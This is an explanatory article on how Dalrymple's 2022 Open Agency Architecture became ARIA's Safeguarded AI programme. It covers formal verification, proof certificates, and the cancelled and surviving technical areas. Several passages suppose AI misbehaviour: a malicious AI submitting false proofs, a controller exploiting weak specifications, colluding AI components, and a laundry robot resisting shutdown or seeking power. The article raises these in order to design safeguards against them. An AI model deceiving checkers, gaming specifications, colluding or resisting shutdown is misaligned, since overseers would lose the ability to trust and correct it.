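# From the 2022 Open Agency Architecture to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: what changed in the design

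## The two designs and the ideas needed to compare them

The Open Agency Architecture is a plan for building a very capable AI system out of separate parts, so that no single program models the world, makes the plans and also carries them out. The software engineer David Dalrymple sketched it on an internet forum in December 2022. The sketch grew into Safeguarded AI, a research programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed with £59m and that is due to end in late 2027. Both designs are based on Dalrymple's view that people could treat AI much as engineers treat a bridge, calculating how it will behave before anyone drives over it. They would describe mathematically the part of the world a system acts on, state exactly what must not happen there, and let the system act only once there is a proof that it will keep within those limits.

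The bet has stayed. Much around it has changed since 2022, including the person in charge.

### From a forum post to a public programme

Dalrymple signs his posts "davidad". According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, he previously co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and held a senior engineering job at Twitter. On 20 December 2022 he posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he described as an early draft that was probably worth reading. In an earlier post he had asked what kind of AI system would help people end the "acute risk period" ethically, without creating worse risks of its own, and the draft was his answer. By "acute risk period" he meant the time when badly built or misused AI could cause a global catastrophe. Four months later Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Gabin Kolly published a long explanation of the draft, "Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment".

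The plan received public money because ARIA lets individual directors shape its research programmes. ARIA is a UK government research funder (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025) that copies the American ARPA model, in which individuals run programmes for a fixed term. A Programme Director typically serves three years, with a possible extension of two (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). In that time the director defines a vision, funds outside teams to pursue it and cuts what isn't working. Dalrymple, who wrote the plan, became a director in 2023 and brought a version of it with him.

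He set it out in a programme thesis, the design document that guides what ARIA funds. Version 1.0 was published in February 2024 with an invitation to criticise it. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced the £59m, to be spent over four years, starting with a £3.5m funding call. Its case to the public was more practical than anything in the forum post. Balancing Britain's power grid had cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement would save a great deal.

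The thesis kept changing. In v1.1 of *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) reported that feedback had persuaded him to bring applications forward, so that people with real problems could shape the tools early, and that he was still rethinking how to organise the machine-learning work. In August 2024 ARIA uploaded another file, named v1.2. Its title line still reads v1.1, but its subtitle has changed from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design". This small edit is in the same direction as several larger ones.

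The table gives the main dates. A "technical area" is one of the programme's funded divisions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2022 | Dalrymple posts the Open Agency Architecture sketch |
| 19 April 2023 | Segerie and Kolly publish their explanation of it |
| February 2024 | Dalrymple publishes v1.0 of the programme thesis |
| March 2024 | He adds a note to the 2022 post, calling it largely outdated |
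| Mid-2024 | Work on the programme begins |
| By August 2024 | v1.1 and v1.2 of the thesis appear |
| 28 November 2025 | Dalrymple explains in an interview why ARIA has cancelled the Machine Learning technical area |
| Early 2026 | ARIA turns the Applications technical area towards cybersecurity |
| Early 2026, before 30 April | Dalrymple hands the programme to Nora Ammann |
| May 2026 | Ammann publishes v2.0 of the thesis |
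| Second half of 2026 | ARIA backs eight cybersecurity projects with £22m |

Two of these dates are inferences. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gives 1 July as the closing day, which puts the eight projects in the second half of the year. The handover date is inferred from ARIA's description of it as recent on 30 April 2026 and from an interview about it with both directors by Kathleen Fisher, who ARIA had said would start as chief executive that February.

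Nora Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, and led it from 2021. She then announced that she was leaving to become technical specialist on Safeguarded AI under Dalrymple. On the website of MATS, a mentoring scheme for AI safety researchers, she describes her field as "AI assurance and civilisational resilience". ARIA says that she had effectively been running the programme alongside Dalrymple, who stays on as technical adviser, and that the change did not affect the contracts of the teams building the tools.

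The programme began to change direction before its new director took over. The largest single cut, the cancellation of Machine Learning, came while Dalrymple was still in charge, because he expected ordinary frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) to gain the needed abilities anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled telling Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team for the next phase. The technology officer asked why they didn't simply stop, and Dalrymple quickly agreed. v2.0 is Ammann's document, but Dalrymple shared at least part of the reasoning behind it.

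### Why an "agency"

"Agency" in "Open Agency Architecture" has a meaning close to the one in "news agency", an organisation in which different people have different jobs. In AI safety writing the word usually means the capacity to pursue goals. Eric Drexler developed the idea at length in early 2023, shortly after Dalrymple's sketch. The Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish, credits the architecture to both men, among others.

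In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposed dividing the work among people and several AI systems. He was responding to a picture that had long dominated thinking about AI risk, in which one powerful agent has its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans, and people may get only one chance to set its goals correctly. In his design, people supply a goal as a prompt, and several generative models each propose plans, most of which are discarded. Separate systems criticise and compare the rest. Other systems, built for particular tasks, carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors watch the results and send the plan back for revision where necessary. The plans have to be explicit because one component must hand them to another, and a badly explained plan is likely to be rejected.

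Drexler didn't think every task needed this arrangement. A single agent can play a board game or drive a car, but people already divide work such as building a factory or developing a drug among planners, managers and auditors for reasons of accountability. He also said that the open agency model describes roles and the relations between them, so one very capable AI model could in principle fill any or all of the roles. The arrangement can help even when its parts are highly capable.

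One reader pointed out in the comments that parts which each behave mostly well can still form a badly behaved whole, for instance because every part does better with a larger budget. The same reader doubted that an organisation with people in the loop could react fast enough to a hostile AI. Drexler guards against the first problem with variety and independent checking, which work only as long as the checkers are competent and don't collude. Dalrymple's design is stricter, requiring each plan to come with a mathematical proof that can be checked without trusting the goodwill of whoever wrote it.

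By March 2024 Dalrymple had stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a name. In a note at the top of the old post, he wrote that the programme thesis had made the draft largely outdated, and added, "I still consider Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture." By that account, the specific 2022 system was gone but the general pattern of separate roles remained. He didn't list what was out of date. He also wrote the note two years before v2.0, so it doesn't show whether the 2026 programme still fits the description.

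### A small power grid

Both designs use the same few technical ideas. A simplified version of the electricity grid, one of the programme's standard examples, is enough to introduce them.

Imagine an island with a wind turbine and a large battery. Its grid should run at a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency falls when the islanders use more power than the turbine and battery supply, and rises when they use less. If it strays too far, equipment shuts down. Once a second, a controller decides how much power the battery should add to the grid or take from it, on top of what the forecast calls for.

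A *world model* is a mathematical description of this situation. Let x be the distance of the frequency from 50 hertz, u the battery's extra power in kilowatts, and e the error in the forecast of wind and demand, also in kilowatts. Then, one second later,

x′ = x + 0.01 (u + e), where e can be anything from −10 to 10.

Dalrymple requires a mathematical model to have a set of possible states and a rule for how they change, and this one has both. It limits the size of forecast errors but does not specify how likely any particular error is.

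A *safety specification* states what must not happen, in the model's own terms. Here it could be that x never goes beyond 0.5 in either direction. The statement is about the grid, and that matters. A rule about the controller alone, such as "never ask for more than 30 kilowatts", might hold perfectly while the lights went out. (The programme's specifications are usually probabilistic: they cap the chance of a harm instead of forbidding it outright.)

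The controller's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A very simple policy is u = −50x, which makes the battery push against any deviation in proportion to its size. In a realistic system, the policy would be a neural network with too many adjustable numbers for anyone to understand it by reading them.

One way to check whether the policy meets the specification is to simulate ten thousand evenings and look for failures. Finding a failure is informative, but finding none doesn't prove that the policy meets the specification, because the evening that breaks the grid may not have been among the ten thousand. Dalrymple made the same criticism of the usual safety tests for chatbots, where evaluators try a finite list of questions and users then ask others.

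*Formal verification* covers every case the model allows in one argument. Substituting the policy into the model gives x′ = 0.5x + 0.01e. If the deviation is at most 0.2 now, the first term is at most 0.1. The second term is also at most 0.1, because the error is at most 10 kilowatts. The deviation a second later is therefore at most 0.2 again. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so a grid that starts within 0.2 hertz of its target always stays within 0.2 hertz, well inside the limit of 0.5.

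The number 0.2 can serve by itself as a *proof certificate* for that argument. A checking program needs to confirm only that the grid starts within 0.2, that the policy keeps it there, and that 0.2 is less than 0.5. Dalrymple borrowed the general idea from computer science, where an algorithm can provide, along with its answer, enough extra information for a second algorithm to check that answer. The second algorithm is simple enough for people to verify by hand. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the programme's certificates as "efficiently checkable arguments" that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification.

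An untrusted AI can therefore do the hard part. The checker applies the same test to 0.2 whether the number came from an engineer, a lucky guess or a malicious model. If the AI proposes 0.1, the checker finds that a deviation of 0.1 can grow to 0.15 in a second and rejects it. If the AI proposes 0.6, the policy does keep the grid within that range, but the checker rejects it because the range is wider than the specification permits. A confused or malicious AI can waste the checker's time, but it could get a false claim accepted only if the checker had a bug. This is the reason for keeping the checker small, and why Dalrymple wanted it to be formally verified.

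For a real grid with a neural-network controller, finding the certificate is far harder than halving a number. In *Safeguarded AI* (v2.0 of the thesis), Ammann concedes that a direct proof may be out of reach there and turns instead to learned certificates, in which a second neural network takes the place of the 0.2. Learned certificates build on the classical Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always decreases as a stable system runs. Training such a network may be feasible where writing a certificate by hand is not, and checking a certificate is far easier than finding one.

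The division of labour already works at some scale for software. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and had found bugs that people had missed for years. Such work used to take experts years. The result is good evidence that AI can do the searching, but it tells us less about grids, because the rules a processor follows are written down exactly, whereas someone has to estimate the island's 10 kilowatts from measurements.

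The estimate may be wrong. If demand runs 30 kilowatts above forecast on a cold evening and stays there, a grid that starts at exactly 50 hertz will be 0.3 hertz low after one second, 0.45 hertz low after two and 0.525 hertz low after three, which is past the limit. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a grid whose forecasts are never off by more than 10 kilowatts.

A capable AI can make this worse without cheating. A second policy could spare the battery by doing nothing until the deviation passes 0.4 hertz and only then pushing back as before. It also meets the specification, because an error of 10 kilowatts can raise the deviation from 0.4 to at most 0.5 hertz. But if the real error reaches 15 kilowatts, the first policy still holds the grid within 0.3 hertz, while the second can break the limit in one second. An AI instructed to save the battery and satisfy the specification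 should pick the second policy. In 2022, a commenter who restated the plan under Dalrymple's post warned of the general problem, that whatever finds the policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

The checker therefore removes the need to trust the AI's reasoning, but people still have to get the model and the specification right. For this reason, Dalrymple's thesis requires teams of humans to audit the models. Ammann expects this burden to grow as AI takes over more of the proving, because people will have to place more of their remaining trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

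## How the 2022 system was meant to work

One person could write the island's model, controller and proof on a single page. In 2022 Dalrymple had much larger tasks in mind, up to building planet-scale infrastructure, and he divided the work among ten components. As he added detail, he became more confident in the overall design but less sure of each part. Kolly and Segerie added a good deal to his description in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* after talking to him, and he proofread the text.

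To see what goes into each component and what comes out, suppose the islanders use the whole system to run their grid.

### Describing the world and what people want

Work would start with an agenda-setting system, which would take in the concerns of stakeholders' representatives and help them agree on a list of principles and outcomes that are open to negotiation. The islanders might list the hospital's supply and the wear on the battery. Kolly and Segerie also have this system recommend which physical process to add to the model next and which moral requirement to formalise next.

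The modellers, which are AI services, would then write the world model. They would take in scientific data and human ideas and produce pieces of mathematics that describe how the world behaves, without judging what is good. People would review these pieces much as programmers review each other's code, commenting in ordinary language. Some modellers would look for sequences of events that the model allows but that people would find very surprising. For example, the island's model does not represent the battery's charge. A modeller could find a sequence in which the battery puts out 10 extra kilowatts for a month without recharging, and a reviewer would see at once that the model needs to include the charge.

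Building the model would be an enormous job for anything larger than an island. Kolly and Segerie compare the finished model to a combination of Google Earth and the video games Grand Theft Auto 4 and Kerbal Space Program. It would have to work at several scales. Most rooms wouldn't need much detail, but a room where a robot is doing a chemistry experiment would need the laws of chemistry, so that the checker can rule out an explosion. Kolly and Segerie also expect the model to include competing theories, since scientists often can't say which one is right.

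Programmers use version-control software, such as Git, to record every change to a program and who approved it. Dalrymple wanted the same for the world model. The system would take in proposed edits and people's verdicts on them, and output the current model with a record of who has reviewed each piece, where one group defers to another, and where groups have agreed to disagree.

The elicitors are also AI services. They help people restate what they want in the formal language of the world model, so that "the lights should stay on" becomes a condition on particular quantities. Some elicitors would look for runs that meet every stated requirement but that people would still hate, such as one that keeps the island's grid at exactly 50 hertz by cutting off half the houses. According to Kolly and Segerie, most of the requirements would be prohibitions, such as not raising anybody's probability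 of dying, and a few would describe the job the system is there to do.

The requirements need their own version control because they depend on the model. If the modellers replace the island's single frequency with two, one at each end of an undersea cable, a requirement about "the frequency" becomes ambiguous until somebody decides which one it refers to. The second version-control system takes in the old requirements and the changed model, and tracks which requirements people must restate.

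### Finding a policy and trying to break it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn a higher score. In the model-based kind, the trials take place inside a model, so the islanders' real grid is never at risk during training. This component takes the world model and the formal requirements and produces a range of policies, each suited to a different weighting of the requirements. For example, one might spare the battery, while another might hold the frequency steadier. Dalrymple pointed to MuZero, a program that mastered Go by planning against a model, as evidence that this approach can beat a single all-purpose network. However, MuZero's model was never meant for people to read, and Kolly and Segerie note that MuZero does badly at games like Stratego, where players hide their pieces from each other. They suggest that language models could supply rough first ideas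 for a policy.

The verified simulator takes in each candidate policy, the model and the requirements, and returns the worst runs it can find so that training can correct them. It does this by branch and bound, a method that divides the possible situations into pieces and calculates a limit on how bad things can get in each one.

The lazy policy from the island does nothing until the deviation passes 0.4 hertz and then pushes back in proportion. The simulator checks whether a grid that starts within 0.5 hertz of its target could be outside that range a second later. A crude calculation over the whole range gives 0.6, which is over the limit, because it combines a deviation of 0.5 with an idle battery and an error of 10 kilowatts. That combination never happens, since the battery isn't idle at 0.5, so the simulator splits the range at 0.4. Up to 0.4 the battery is idle, and the deviation can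 reach at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Beyond 0.4 the battery halves the deviation before the error is added, so it can reach at most 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. The two pieces cover every case, so the grid stays within 0.5 hertz of its target.

The AI helps by making a good guess about where to split. If it had suggested 0.3, the lower piece would pass, but the upper piece would fail the crude test again and the simulator would have to split again. As with the certificates, a bad guess only wastes time. If forecasts could be wrong by 15 kilowatts, the lazy policy would fail however many splits the simulator made, and the simulator would send the failing run back as training material.

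### Choosing a policy and acting on it

The bargaining solver calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each surviving policy. It picks a compromise that nobody could improve for one stakeholder without making another worse off.

The stakeholders can still refuse the proposed policy. They review reports on the policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide together whether to go ahead, perhaps by a weighted majority vote. Kolly and Segerie also put ordinary safety checks at this stage, such as having testers attack the policy or studying the inside of the network. These checks might add little if the proofs are sound, but Dalrymple expected at least one stakeholder to want them.

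The last component is the deployed top-level policy. It uses a coarse model of the world to keep the computation manageable, and delegates detailed work to short-lived task policies. On the island, it might set how much charge to hold in reserve today, then train a task policy to keep the frequency steady for the next minute. The top-level policy gets its information from a large collection of state estimators, programs that infer what is happening from instrument readings. Dalrymple wanted many of them so that a few faulty or deceptive ones couldn't mislead the whole system.

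This arrangement places a lot of trust in the top-level policy. People review it before they deploy it, but it then writes the scoring rules for the task policies itself. Kolly and Segerie list several further limits on the task policies. Each policy could be confined to one place or one kind of work, and several might have to agree before anything happens, as with the triplicated systems in aircraft. If the whole system malfunctions, people can delete the top-level policy and repeat the earlier steps.

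### Four claims the plan depends on

Dalrymple named four claims and said that the plan would work if they were all true.

*Scientific sufficiency* is the claim that a purely descriptive model can cover enough of the world, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period, while a group of people fully understands it as scientists understand existing science. The claim is false if every model that is accurate enough is too complicated for people to follow. Kolly and Segerie add that the model mustn't be too slow to train on. The model can leave out parts of the world. It doesn't need a complete theory of physics, for instance, because a policy that might interfere with experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, would fail the check. Even so, Dalrymple agreed that building the model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, though he thought it would cost less than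 CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

One reviewer of the explanation found that comparison very implausible. The reviewer also doubted that anybody could use the method to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which seemed about the least that useful AI should be able to do. Another worry is that the people who have to check the model may not understand it. Dalrymple wanted it to use infra-Bayesianism, a branch of mathematics that represents uncertainty with ranges of probabilities. According to Kolly and Segerie, Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, has claimed that only three people in the world fully understand its main exposition. Experts from every science would have to check models written in that form.

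*Deontic sufficiency* is the claim that the requirements can be expressed as features that people can understand, which score any finite run of the world at zero or below. It also holds that humanity very probably survives if every score stays near zero, and that existing science offers some way to keep the scores there. Kolly and Segerie relay Dalrymple's example that you can protect your hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without knowing anything about music. Dalrymple also compared formal requirements to laws, which have limited many of the worst harms without describing a good life. A run that scores zero on every feature and still ends in disaster would refute one proposed list of features. The claim itself is false if every list strict enough to exclude disaster is too strict for any useful policy to satisfy.

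*Model-checking feasibility* is the claim that people could train policies whose performance a verified checker can bound with high confidence, soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to prefer this to what it was doing before. It would be false if checkers could not handle useful policies, or if the method worked but arrived too late. Kolly and Segerie saw hope in the growing size of the networks that researchers could verify, from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. But checks on policies trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments. Verifying how a large network responds to small changes in one image is also much narrower than verifying what a policy will do to a city.

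*Time-bounded optimisation* is the claim that training with a time limit can produce capable agents that avoid lock-in, meaning changes that people can't later undo. The agent's score turns sharply negative if it is still running after its deadline. Suppose a laundry robot can earn up to one point a second for ten minutes and loses 1,200 points if it is still on after that. Shutting down in time loses it at most 600 points, so that is the better plan as long as it can be certain of shutting down. The robot shuts itself down, so nobody has to press a button that it might try to stop people from pressing.

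Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this claim, but the arithmetic covers only the robot's own incentive to keep running. The robot could still seek power within its ten minutes if that helped with the laundry, and somebody with longer plans could pay it to do lasting damage. Training might also produce an agent that pursues something other than its score when it meets a new situation. An agent that kept to its deadline and still did something irreversible to people would count against the claim. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) have tried a different route to agents that accept being switched off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, they work on training agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they have no preference about how long they run.

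Dalrymple argued that if any of the four claims failed, people would find out before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This argument is most convincing for model checking, because if the checker can't establish a bound, the islanders have no certificate and don't switch the controller on.

Failures of scientific sufficiency can be harder to notice. The modellers caught the everlasting battery because a month of free power looks odd, but a run in which no cable ever snaps looks normal. If nobody had put snapping cables into the model, the proof would still succeed, and the islanders would learn of the omission only when a cable snapped. Comparing the model with fresh measurements would catch common omissions, but it helps least with rare events, which matter most here. Similarly, the elicitors might search for a long time without finding a run that people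 would hate, and one could still exist.

Small experiments could have exposed some of these problems with little effort. A commenter under the 2022 post argued that if the treatment of uncertainty worked, there should be a tiny example showing it, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and had it on a list of things to demonstrate. Kolly and Segerie proposed a toy version of the video game Super Mario that used the same mathematics. About two years later, one of them complained under the post that nobody had published such a prototype. A reader who had studied the mathematics under Kosoy replied that neither of them could guess what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario would be.

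### Decades or a week

The two accounts give very different time limits for the top-level policy. Dalrymple wrote in 2022 that the founding coalition might set the limit at "some number of decades", weighing the harm of locking in one arrangement for that long against the time researchers would need to solve alignment more fully. In the 2023 explanation, Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents under it. They say Dalrymple hoped to find requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until something better came along, and they warn about relying on a partial solution for decades.

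The figures may refer to different things. The whole arrangement might last for decades while each run of the policy lasts a week, after which people decide whether to start another. Dalrymple described something like this in reply to a reader, with top-level agents that run for days and human operators who decide whether to redeploy them. But in 2022 he applied "decades" to the policy itself, so this is an interpretation, and he may have changed his mind.

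A time limit of decades requires a model that stays accurate for decades, including through the changes that the system itself makes to the world. A limit of a week is far easier to satisfy, but small risks add up over repeated runs. If each weekly run carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance over twenty years would be about 10%. Reviewers would also have to approve more than a thousand runs in that time, each as carefully as the first. And a weekly proof covers only what happens that week, so a policy could start something that causes harm a month later, unless the requirements also cover the state in which each run leaves the world.

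### Where the general intelligence would be

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, objected to Drexler's idea of dividing AI into services. He argued that such a design has two likely outcomes. Either the parts lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, and don't matter, or one of them contains enough artificial general intelligence (AGI) to bring back the whole alignment problem. He added that undivided systems would probably grow more capable and end the world before people using divided ones could save it.

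Soares published this in July 2022, five months before Dalrymple's sketch. Dalrymple copied its first argument into the comments under his own post, as an objection he expected from Soares, and answered it. He also gave GPT-3.5 a sample of Soares's criticisms of related ideas and posted the output, labelled as generated text, which called the proposal ambitious and exciting. Drexler seems to have confused the two comments when he joined the thread, since he attributed the objection, which Soares wrote, to "GTP-Nate".

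Dalrymple accepted the second half of the dilemma. He replied that the planner would be the part with "enough AGI", and that formal specifications and model checking would keep it directed at the right objective. He also accepted that the plan avoids the central problem of alignment, if that problem is to build a system humanity could happily defer to forever. He thought people would eventually have to solve that problem, but his plan was a compromise for a world in which AI was arriving quickly and the theory wasn't ready.

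On a different point, Drexler replied that his proposal never assumed limited intelligence. He argued that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to collude under conditions that are natural to set up. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* makes this case for systems that only answer questions. Dalrymple agreed that this holds for carefully designed arrangements of many systems. With only two, as when one AI argues against another, he expected collusion to become almost certain as they grew more capable.

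Drexler's reply leaves most of Soares's objection unanswered, because a single misaligned planner could do harm without help from other systems. Dalrymple's reply is stronger for the planner, because the planner's work must pass a check that doesn't depend on its honesty, but weaker for the other parts. Kolly and Segerie describe the modellers as language models close to AGI and say that the top-level policy could function almost like an AGI, so these parts might be dangerously intelligent too. People have to catch the modellers' errors by reading their work.

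Dalrymple relied here on a principle he called factoring learned information through human understanding. What the AI has learned about the world affects the plan only if people can understand it, and they discard the rest. He thought this was feasible for world models but not for policies. In Go, for example, the rules are simple enough for anyone to learn, but the best way of playing is beyond human understanding. He warned reviewers not to rely on a language model's explanation of what a formal model means, since such explanations are often untrue.

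Another commenter thought that Dalrymple had placed the central problem at too high a level. In the commenter's view, the hard part is to build any system that gains a lot of new understanding, enough for some impressive real-world task, without killing people. That would put the danger in the modelling stage. A defender of the plan replied that modelling would mostly consolidate known science, and that the planner would do the fast and inventive engineering. This defence depends on how complete known science is for the task. If the modellers must make new discoveries to describe the world well enough, their reviewers will be checking claims that no person has made before.

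### Cost, timing and the number of parts

Kolly and Segerie quote Soares as sceptical that Dalrymple's technical hopes would work out, but impressed that the plan might be feasible if they did. They themselves wrote that "this plan is crazy", and that the difficulty of the problem was crazy too.

They worried first that training a policy in this way would be slow and expensive. They thought the major AI laboratories would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing. A laboratory that refused would gain an advantage over the others.

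Timing makes this worse, because the modellers have to be close to AGI before they can turn the world's scientific knowledge into mathematics. The project therefore can't start until AGI is near, and by then somebody else may build AGI first. Kolly and Segerie thought the modellers would need more ability than it takes to publish at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and that an AI able to publish there could begin to improve itself. If so, the plan would already be urgent by the time AI was good enough to start it, and only firm global coordination would leave time to finish. They suspected that OpenAI's approach at the time, having AI help with alignment research, might be more realistic because it needed less capable AI.

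Their third criticism was that the plan has too many parts that must all work. If each of Dalrymple's four claims independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. The claims aren't independent, because an AI that could write the world model would probably help with the checking too. But the four claims leave out the politics. Kolly and Segerie pointed out that somebody would also have to decide who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each one gets.

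Against these difficulties, they pointed to completed projects such as the Large Hadron Collider and aircraft models that have never had a severe accident. They also valued the fact that, if the plan failed, an unfinished world model wouldn't speed up a race to AGI. One author returned to the post two years later and still knew of no other plan that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period in a fairly democratic way. But international coordination had turned out to be an even bigger obstacle than expected, and the author thought the plan was "probably not going to happen in time".

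## The technical areas: three in 2024, two in 2026

For the public programme, Dalrymple divided his plan into pieces that separate teams could bid for and grouped them into three technical areas. Scaffolding would build the languages and software for writing world models and safety specifications and for checking proofs. Machine Learning would adapt frontier models to do the modelling, proving and control. Applications would use the results in a real industry. ARIA cancelled Machine Learning in 2025, before choosing anyone to run it, so two areas remain.

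ARIA's documents usually refer to the areas by number, and the numbering changed in 2026. In 2024 and 2025, "TA1" meant Scaffolding, "TA2" meant Machine Learning and "TA3" meant Applications. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann renamed Scaffolding "Tooling" and kept it as TA1, while Applications became TA2. "TA2" therefore refers to different areas in calls for proposals from 2025 and 2026.

### Three objections to answer

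Dalrymple designed each area to refute a possible objection. Scaffolding was his answer to the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. He wanted a tool that would let experts who aren't mathematicians describe their own systems and connect those descriptions across fields. For instance, a lockdown in an epidemic model should change the demand for power in a grid model.

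The Machine Learning area had to produce a counterexample to the objection that training an AI system to provably meet such a specification would cost too much to be competitive. The counterexample was to be a learned controller for some important and complicated system, with a proven limit on the probability of harm. It also had to outperform controllers without a proof and cope better with shocks. Dalrymple asked for this only in simulation.

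The last objection was that nobody would use such systems even if they worked, because the economy would adopt ordinary AI instead. The Applications teams were to answer it by getting an organisation to keep one such system running in production.

On the island, this would mean that the grid's own engineers could write down the model, that the trained controller managed the battery better than the old one while keeping its proof, and that the grid company left it switched on. Dalrymple thought the programme would be worthwhile if any one of the three demonstrations succeeded. If all three did, he believed the programme would have found "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

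### Revisions during 2024

In the original thesis, Dalrymple divided Scaffolding into theory, backend software and human-computer interface. He divided Machine Learning into world-modelling, proof search, training for certifiable behaviour, and a "sociotechnical gate" where stakeholders would decide on acceptable risks and releases.

Dalrymple then revised the plan twice, and both revised texts are labelled v1.1. The first revision only brought the applications area forward, putting its first call straight after the theory call instead of last. The second, from August 2024, made larger changes, and ARIA named its file v1.2.

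There Dalrymple removed the formal subareas from Machine Learning, since he expected to give all its work to one team. He replaced them with four objectives: world-modelling, coherent reasoning, safety guarantees and policy training. Coherent reasoning, which was new, meant training AI systems to estimate conditional probabilities from a world model, such as the chance that the island's frequency leaves its limits if a storm arrives while the battery is half empty.

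He added it because he had widened his idea of an acceptable guarantee. The original thesis called for strict limits on the probability of harm, which a checker could confirm. The revised thesis also allowed estimates that are sure to become correct only as computation grows without limit, as long as training included a search for the worst cases. This standard is looser because any real computation stops, and its estimate may still be wrong at that point.

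Dalrymple also moved the sociotechnical work into Scaffolding, as its fourth subarea. He expected several academic groups to do it and to publish openly, which didn't suit an area that he wanted one secure institution to run. As a useful side effect, the move separated the people studying release decisions from the organisation that would make them. In 2025 ARIA also gave the sociotechnical teams the job of looking for weaknesses in that organisation's procedures.

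### Where the ten components went

The table matches the ten components of the 2022 sketch to the technical areas by function. The matching is an interpretation, and some rows are approximate.

| 2022 component | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting system | Scaffolding: sociotechnical integration (in Machine Learning until August 2024) | Tooling: sociotechnical integration |
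| Modellers | Machine Learning: world-modelling | No dedicated successor; general-purpose models do the drafting |
| Version control for the world model | Scaffolding: theory and backend | Tooling: theory and infrastructure |
| Elicitors | Machine Learning: world-modelling; Scaffolding: human-computer interface | Tooling: human-AI interaction, without specially trained models |
| Version control for requirements | Scaffolding: theory and backend | Tooling: theory and infrastructure |
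| Model-based reinforcement learning | Machine Learning: policy training | No successor |
| Verified simulator | Machine Learning: safety guarantees; Scaffolding: backend | Tooling: infrastructure |
| Bargaining solver | Scaffolding: sociotechnical integration (in Machine Learning until August 2024) | Tooling: sociotechnical integration, as a research question |
| Review process | Scaffolding: sociotechnical integration and human-computer interface | Tooling, in part: help with auditing, but no go/no-go decision |
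| Deployed top-level policy | No successor; separate narrow systems in Applications | No successor |

The 2022 design had a top-level policy that would work at the scale of the planet, training and supervising short-lived task policies. By 2024 Dalrymple had dropped it and planned for two to four teams, each building a system for one industry. Those systems resemble the 2022 task policies, but nobody in the 2024 programme had the job of building a supervisor for them.

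The two version-control systems have survived best, and Ammann has expanded their role. In 2024 they were to record changes to world models, specifications, networks and proofs. In the 2026 thesis the store also holds programs, and many AI agents work on their own copies of it at once. A change can depend on a proof. For example, the database accepts a new theorem only after the checker has accepted its proof.

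Policy training has no successor in the table because no area now develops general methods for it. It could still return inside a particular project, such as the combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that Ammann mentions as a possible later application. The bargaining solver's row could overstate continuity, since the solver continues only as a subject of study for social scientists and nobody is building one as part of a larger system.

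### Open tools and a secret laboratory

The money and the rules about ownership also differed by area. These were the plans before the cancellation:

| Area in 2024–25 | Money and teams | Ownership of results |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: theory | £3.5m first call; 22 projects | Open |
| Scaffolding: backend and human-computer interface | £14.2m; three to six teams | Open |
| Scaffolding: sociotechnical integration | Six teams | Open |
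| Machine Learning | £1m for up to five teams to write plans, then £18m for one organisation | Secret unless the organisation decided otherwise |
| Applications | £5.4m for a first phase, then two to four full teams | Ordinary commercial ownership |

The 22 theory projects had to contribute to a single definition of the programme's languages, about as long as a dissertation. One of the projects belongs to Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematics of uncertainty Dalrymple had wanted to use in 2022. The backend contracts were to last 27 months and the interface contracts 30. Innovate UK Business Connect lists a decision after the first 12 months on whether each team should continue.

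Dalrymple wanted Scaffolding's code to be open source, with no patents on it unless the owners pledged not to use them aggressively. This would help people adopt the tools. He also hoped that governments and companies would one day use the checker to verify each other's AI systems against agreed rules, which would be harder if many different owners held private rights to it.

Machine Learning was to work under nearly opposite rules. Its organisation would need secure premises, strict non-disclosure agreements and controls on staff devices. Dalrymple wanted to keep most of the concrete algorithmic ideas secret, and expected the organisation to use trade secrets more often than patents, which have to describe the invention publicly.

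He thought secrecy was necessary because the work could help people misuse AI even as it reduced the risk of accidents. A method for training AI systems that provably satisfy any specification would also work for a harmful one. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) leaked, nobody could take them back.

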